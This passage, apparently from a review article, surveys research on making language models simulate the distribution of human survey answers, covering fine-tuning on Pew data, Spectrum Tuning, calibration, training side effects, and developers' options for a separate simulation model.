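Newer models still have this problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow method of producing silicon samples with GPT-5.4, for a country that such research had seldom covered. The fast method was at least as accurate and needed much less computing, but samples from both methods differed meaningfully from the human ones.

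Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject and the prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test on the European Social Survey in which simulated country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (median −0.03). Naming the country in the prompt raised the median correlation to 0.52. The paper also describes a much better result from market research, where a model answered in its own words and software converted each answer to a point on a scale. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, this method reproduced people's ranking of the products with about 90% of the reliability people show when asked twice.

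Researchers who use silicon samples have to choose a model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the details in each backstory, and a way of getting answers on a scale. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how these four choices affect the match with human data. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports the one that best matches an existing survey will probably overstate how well the method would predict a new one.

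### Fine-tuning on survey data

Prompts can only draw on what a model has already learned. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how particular groups answer survey questions. They collected 3,229 questions from Pew polls that aren't in OpinionQA, along with the answers of 22 American groups, such as southerners, Republicans and people with incomes under $30,000. Each training example contained a group's name and a question. Training moved the model's probability for each answer letter towards the share of the group that chose that answer, by minimizing forward KL divergence.

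The researchers tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from each group's answers. The last row compares random samples of respondents with the full set, to show how much distance chance alone would produce.

| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
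|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Samples of people | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 46%, although the averages in the table imply 32% to 40%. Before training, Llama 2 7B was hardly better than an even split across the answer choices. Training closed nearly half the gap between the model's results with its best prompt and the samples of people. The improvement was fairly even across the 22 groups.

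It also improved the model's predictions for age groups, none of which were in the training data, about as much as its predictions for the groups it was trained on. The model learned that people with similar levels of education tend to give similar answers, a pattern missing from the untrained model's predictions. This partly answers Sorensen and colleagues' doubt about whether survey training would generalise to new questions. All the tests covered Americans, however, and the researchers leave open how well the method handles combinations of identities or changes of opinion over time.

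The results depend heavily on the training data, and also on the starting model. Llama 2 7B's distance on OpinionQA was 0.163 after training on only each group's most common answer, compared with 0.106 after training on the full shares of answers. The chat version began at 0.308, much worse than an even split. Training brought it to 0.109 on OpinionQA, almost level with the version that started from the pretrained model, but on the General Social Survey it did clearly worse, at 0.148 compared with 0.121 for that version.

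The prompt names a group, so the method has no single target population. The researchers still chose which groups to include and gave each the same number of training examples. The targets for some groups are based on few people. In one 2021 Pew survey, 0.7% of respondents were Muslim and 0.6% were atheist.

### Spectrum Tuning

Training on surveys teaches a model one kind of task, while Spectrum Tuning uses more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Each task has many acceptable answers. The tasks cover people's opinions and chatbot preferences, poems, lists of baby names and draws from a pack of cards.

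Each training text starts with a description of the task, followed by many examples in random order. One text might contain a single person's answers to a series of questions, and another a list of Asian countries. The model learns to predict only the answers. For the first answer, it has only the description to use, so it does best by giving each plausible answer the right probability. For later answers, it can also learn from the earlier ones, for instance that the person tends to be conservative. The researchers train the model on each text only once, so that it learns the distributions instead of memorising particular answers.

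This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the range of a model's outputs. Models trained the same way on tasks with one right answer matched target distributions less well than models trained on the same amount of varied data.

They applied Spectrum Tuning to pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested each tuned model on seven datasets from sources it hadn't trained on. In 21 comparisons with the pretrained models, the tuned models' answers were closer to the target in 10, not significantly different in 10 and further from it in one. The table shows the results on GlobalOpinionQA, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of Jensen-Shannon distance.

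| Model | Pretrained | Ordinary tuned version | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Spectrum Tuning improves greatly on the ordinary tuned versions but only slightly on the pretrained models. On questions from a study of democratic deliberation, it barely changed the pretrained models' results. Some of the clearest gains came on random draws from an urn, which are weak evidence about opinions. The pretrained models received no worked examples in these tests and put only about half their probability on valid answers, so these results may understate their ability.

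When Spectrum Tuning started from ordinary tuned models, their average distance from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same final distance as when it started from pretrained models. Ordinary tuning had therefore not permanently removed the ability to give well-spread answers, though Spectrum Tuning might have retaught that ability rather than uncovered it.

To test drafting in many voices, the researchers counted how many different valid outputs a model produced in 100 attempts at 22 tasks. Given only a description, ordinary tuned Gemma and Qwen each produced five or six, because they kept repeating themselves. Pretrained models were more varied, but fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid. After Spectrum Tuning, Gemma produced 40.5, Qwen 32.2 and Llama 37.4.

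People also judged Gemma's answers to two sets of 100 open-ended requests. Spectrum Tuning increased the number of different usable answers on one set but made no significant difference on the other. Many requests in that second set had specific conditions, such as an answer in five words, that the models often failed to meet.

Models trained this way are somewhat less helpful than ordinary tuned ones. They generally did worse on tests of general ability, though about as well as the pretrained models, and the researchers expect people to prefer the ordinary models' replies in a chat. They also follow any description, so a developer would have to add safety training. As in survey training, the prompt sets the target population, but the training answers come only from people in the 40 or so sources, which the researchers admit they assembled in a somewhat ad hoc way.

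### Calibration with a small amount of human data

Calibration corrects a model's answers afterwards without changing the model, so it doesn't make the model less helpful. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* tested it on 15 models and three surveys of health, public opinion and values. In one example, a model's answers about trust in doctors and nurses split 60/20/20/0 across four options, while people's answers split 25/50/10/15. The researchers fit a regression that predicts each human share from the model's matching share, then rescale the predictions to add up to 100%.

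This improved the match in 94.8% of the combinations of model, survey and method. The average gain was 16.3 points on an alignment score from 0 to 100. One to ten questions with known answers were often enough to get most of the benefit.

Calibration can correct a model's overconfidence, but not errors in how it ranks the answers by popularity. In the example, the model gives 20% to both the second and the third option, so the regression must give both the same corrected share, although people chose one five times as often as the other.

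Much of the gain may come from moving answers towards an even split. On the World Values Survey, when the prompt named no group, nine of the 15 combinations of five leading models and three methods scored exactly 80.3. That would happen if the regression gave every option the same share, whatever the model answered. The gain was also only about 5 points when models stated percentages, which were already closer to people's answers.

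The researchers tested calibration on new questions, but these came from the same surveys that had supplied the corrections. The benefit also varied between groups. For stated percentages, the five models' average score rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa and fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. The choice of survey therefore determines the target population, and a correction that helps on average can make a model worse for people it already represented well.

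### Side effects of distributional training

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) examines what else changes when a model learns to match a distribution. Jo trained the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on answers to OpinionQA. Its average distance from the American public fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards on questions it hadn't seen. Flattening the original model's answers by whichever single amount worked best reduced the distance to 0.17, so correcting overconfidence may account for about half of the improvement.

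Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The model's results improved for nearly every combination of topics. For example, training on questions about politics or Covid considerably improved its results on questions about trust in institutions.

But the model also got worse at multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and medicine, though its replies to a few ordinary requests didn't noticeably change. Jo suspects that the model learned to spread probability over answer letters and then did the same on questions with one right answer. Teaching an assistant that people disagree about politics wouldn't be worthwhile if it made the assistant less sure of the facts.

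Training on *Family Feud*, a game show that asks contestants to guess how 100 people answered a question, had different effects. The model became better at the same exam questions but worse at creative writing. It cut off about a third of its stories early and usually left out the punchline of its jokes, although the jokes were more varied. The side effects therefore depended on the training data in ways that would have been hard to predict. A single experiment on a model this small can't show whether they would occur in a large one.

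### The options open to a developer

A developer could release the pretrained model as well as the assistant. This would help researchers build simulators, because pretrained models are usually better starting points than tuned ones, though researchers would still have to make them follow descriptions reliably. Safety is a more serious objection, and it grows stronger as models become more capable. *Spectrum Tuning* notes that pretrained models also don't refuse any description, and accepts this as one justification for withholding those with advanced capabilities.

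A separate simulation mode with its own model would avoid asking an assistant to act like an ordinary person. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for simulating chatbot users. They trained a pretrained Llama 3 8B to write the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, given a summary of what the user wanted. On a measure of how varied the opening messages were, this model scored 94.55%, real users scored 94.01%, and GPT-4o, told to act as a user, scored 74.42%. They also found that better assistants made worse simulators, and that training a simulator worked better when starting from the pretrained model than from the tuned one.

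Even so, the pretrained model wasn't a good simulator before this training. It was slightly worse than its tuned version at predicting what real users wrote, with a perplexity of 40.86 against 36.29. The specially trained model reached 7.42. Post-training therefore seems necessary for simulation too, but with a different goal.

A good simulator could also improve the assistant. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% with the model that Naous and colleagues trained, whose requests were less direct. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants trained with role-playing models as users did much worse when tested with a purpose-trained simulator, while an assistant trained with that simulator did well with both. These studies simulated how people write to chatbots, not what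 they think about politics, but they give developers a commercial reason to use separate models as assistants and simulators.

A simulation mode would cost more to build and maintain, and people could misuse it. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* warns that accurate models of social groups could help with targeted advertising or misinformation. A developer could limit the mode's output to percentages so that it couldn't write propaganda, but a campaign could still use it to find out which message would work on which group.

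One model for both jobs would be simpler for users, but it would have to recognise which job each request called for. Preference matching, for example, would make a model give answers in proportion to its raters' preferences, so someone asking for advice would get a recommendation drawn at random from that mix. *Spectrum Tuning* leaves open whether chat and varied output can coexist in one model or are fundamentally in tension.

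For multiple-choice questions, an ordinary assistant may be enough. It can estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, such as a 60/40 split, and a random-number generator can then draw simulated answers in those proportions. This requires no new training and gets round the assistant's inability to sample, but it doesn't correct errors in the assistant's estimates or produce text in different voices. For text, the evidence so far favours a separate model, since Spectrum Tuning reduced some general ability and the user simulator worked better when it wasn't built from an assistant.

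All these options risk stereotyping people. Prompting a model to answer as a Muslim or a southerner treats that label as the source of the person's opinions. Asking for a distribution is better than asking for one typical answer because it allows for disagreement within a group, but a user can still treat the group's average as a description of each member. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* suggests that models may also exaggerate the differences between groups.

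Another worry is that simulations will replace real respondents. Suh and colleagues present their method as a way to test draft questions and decide which groups need larger samples, "not as a replacement for human participants". Jo goes further and suggests that an accurate model might forecast a vote on a California ballot measure without extensive polling. But survey training and calibration both depend on recent surveys, so if organisations stopped asking people, the models would gradually go out of date. Simulation is also most tempting where there is no survey to check the result against. A polling company could reasonably use a model to find which of ten draft questions are likely to confuse people, then put the best one to real respondents. But if it published the simulated percentages as public opinion, it would have to run the real survey to find out whether they were right.
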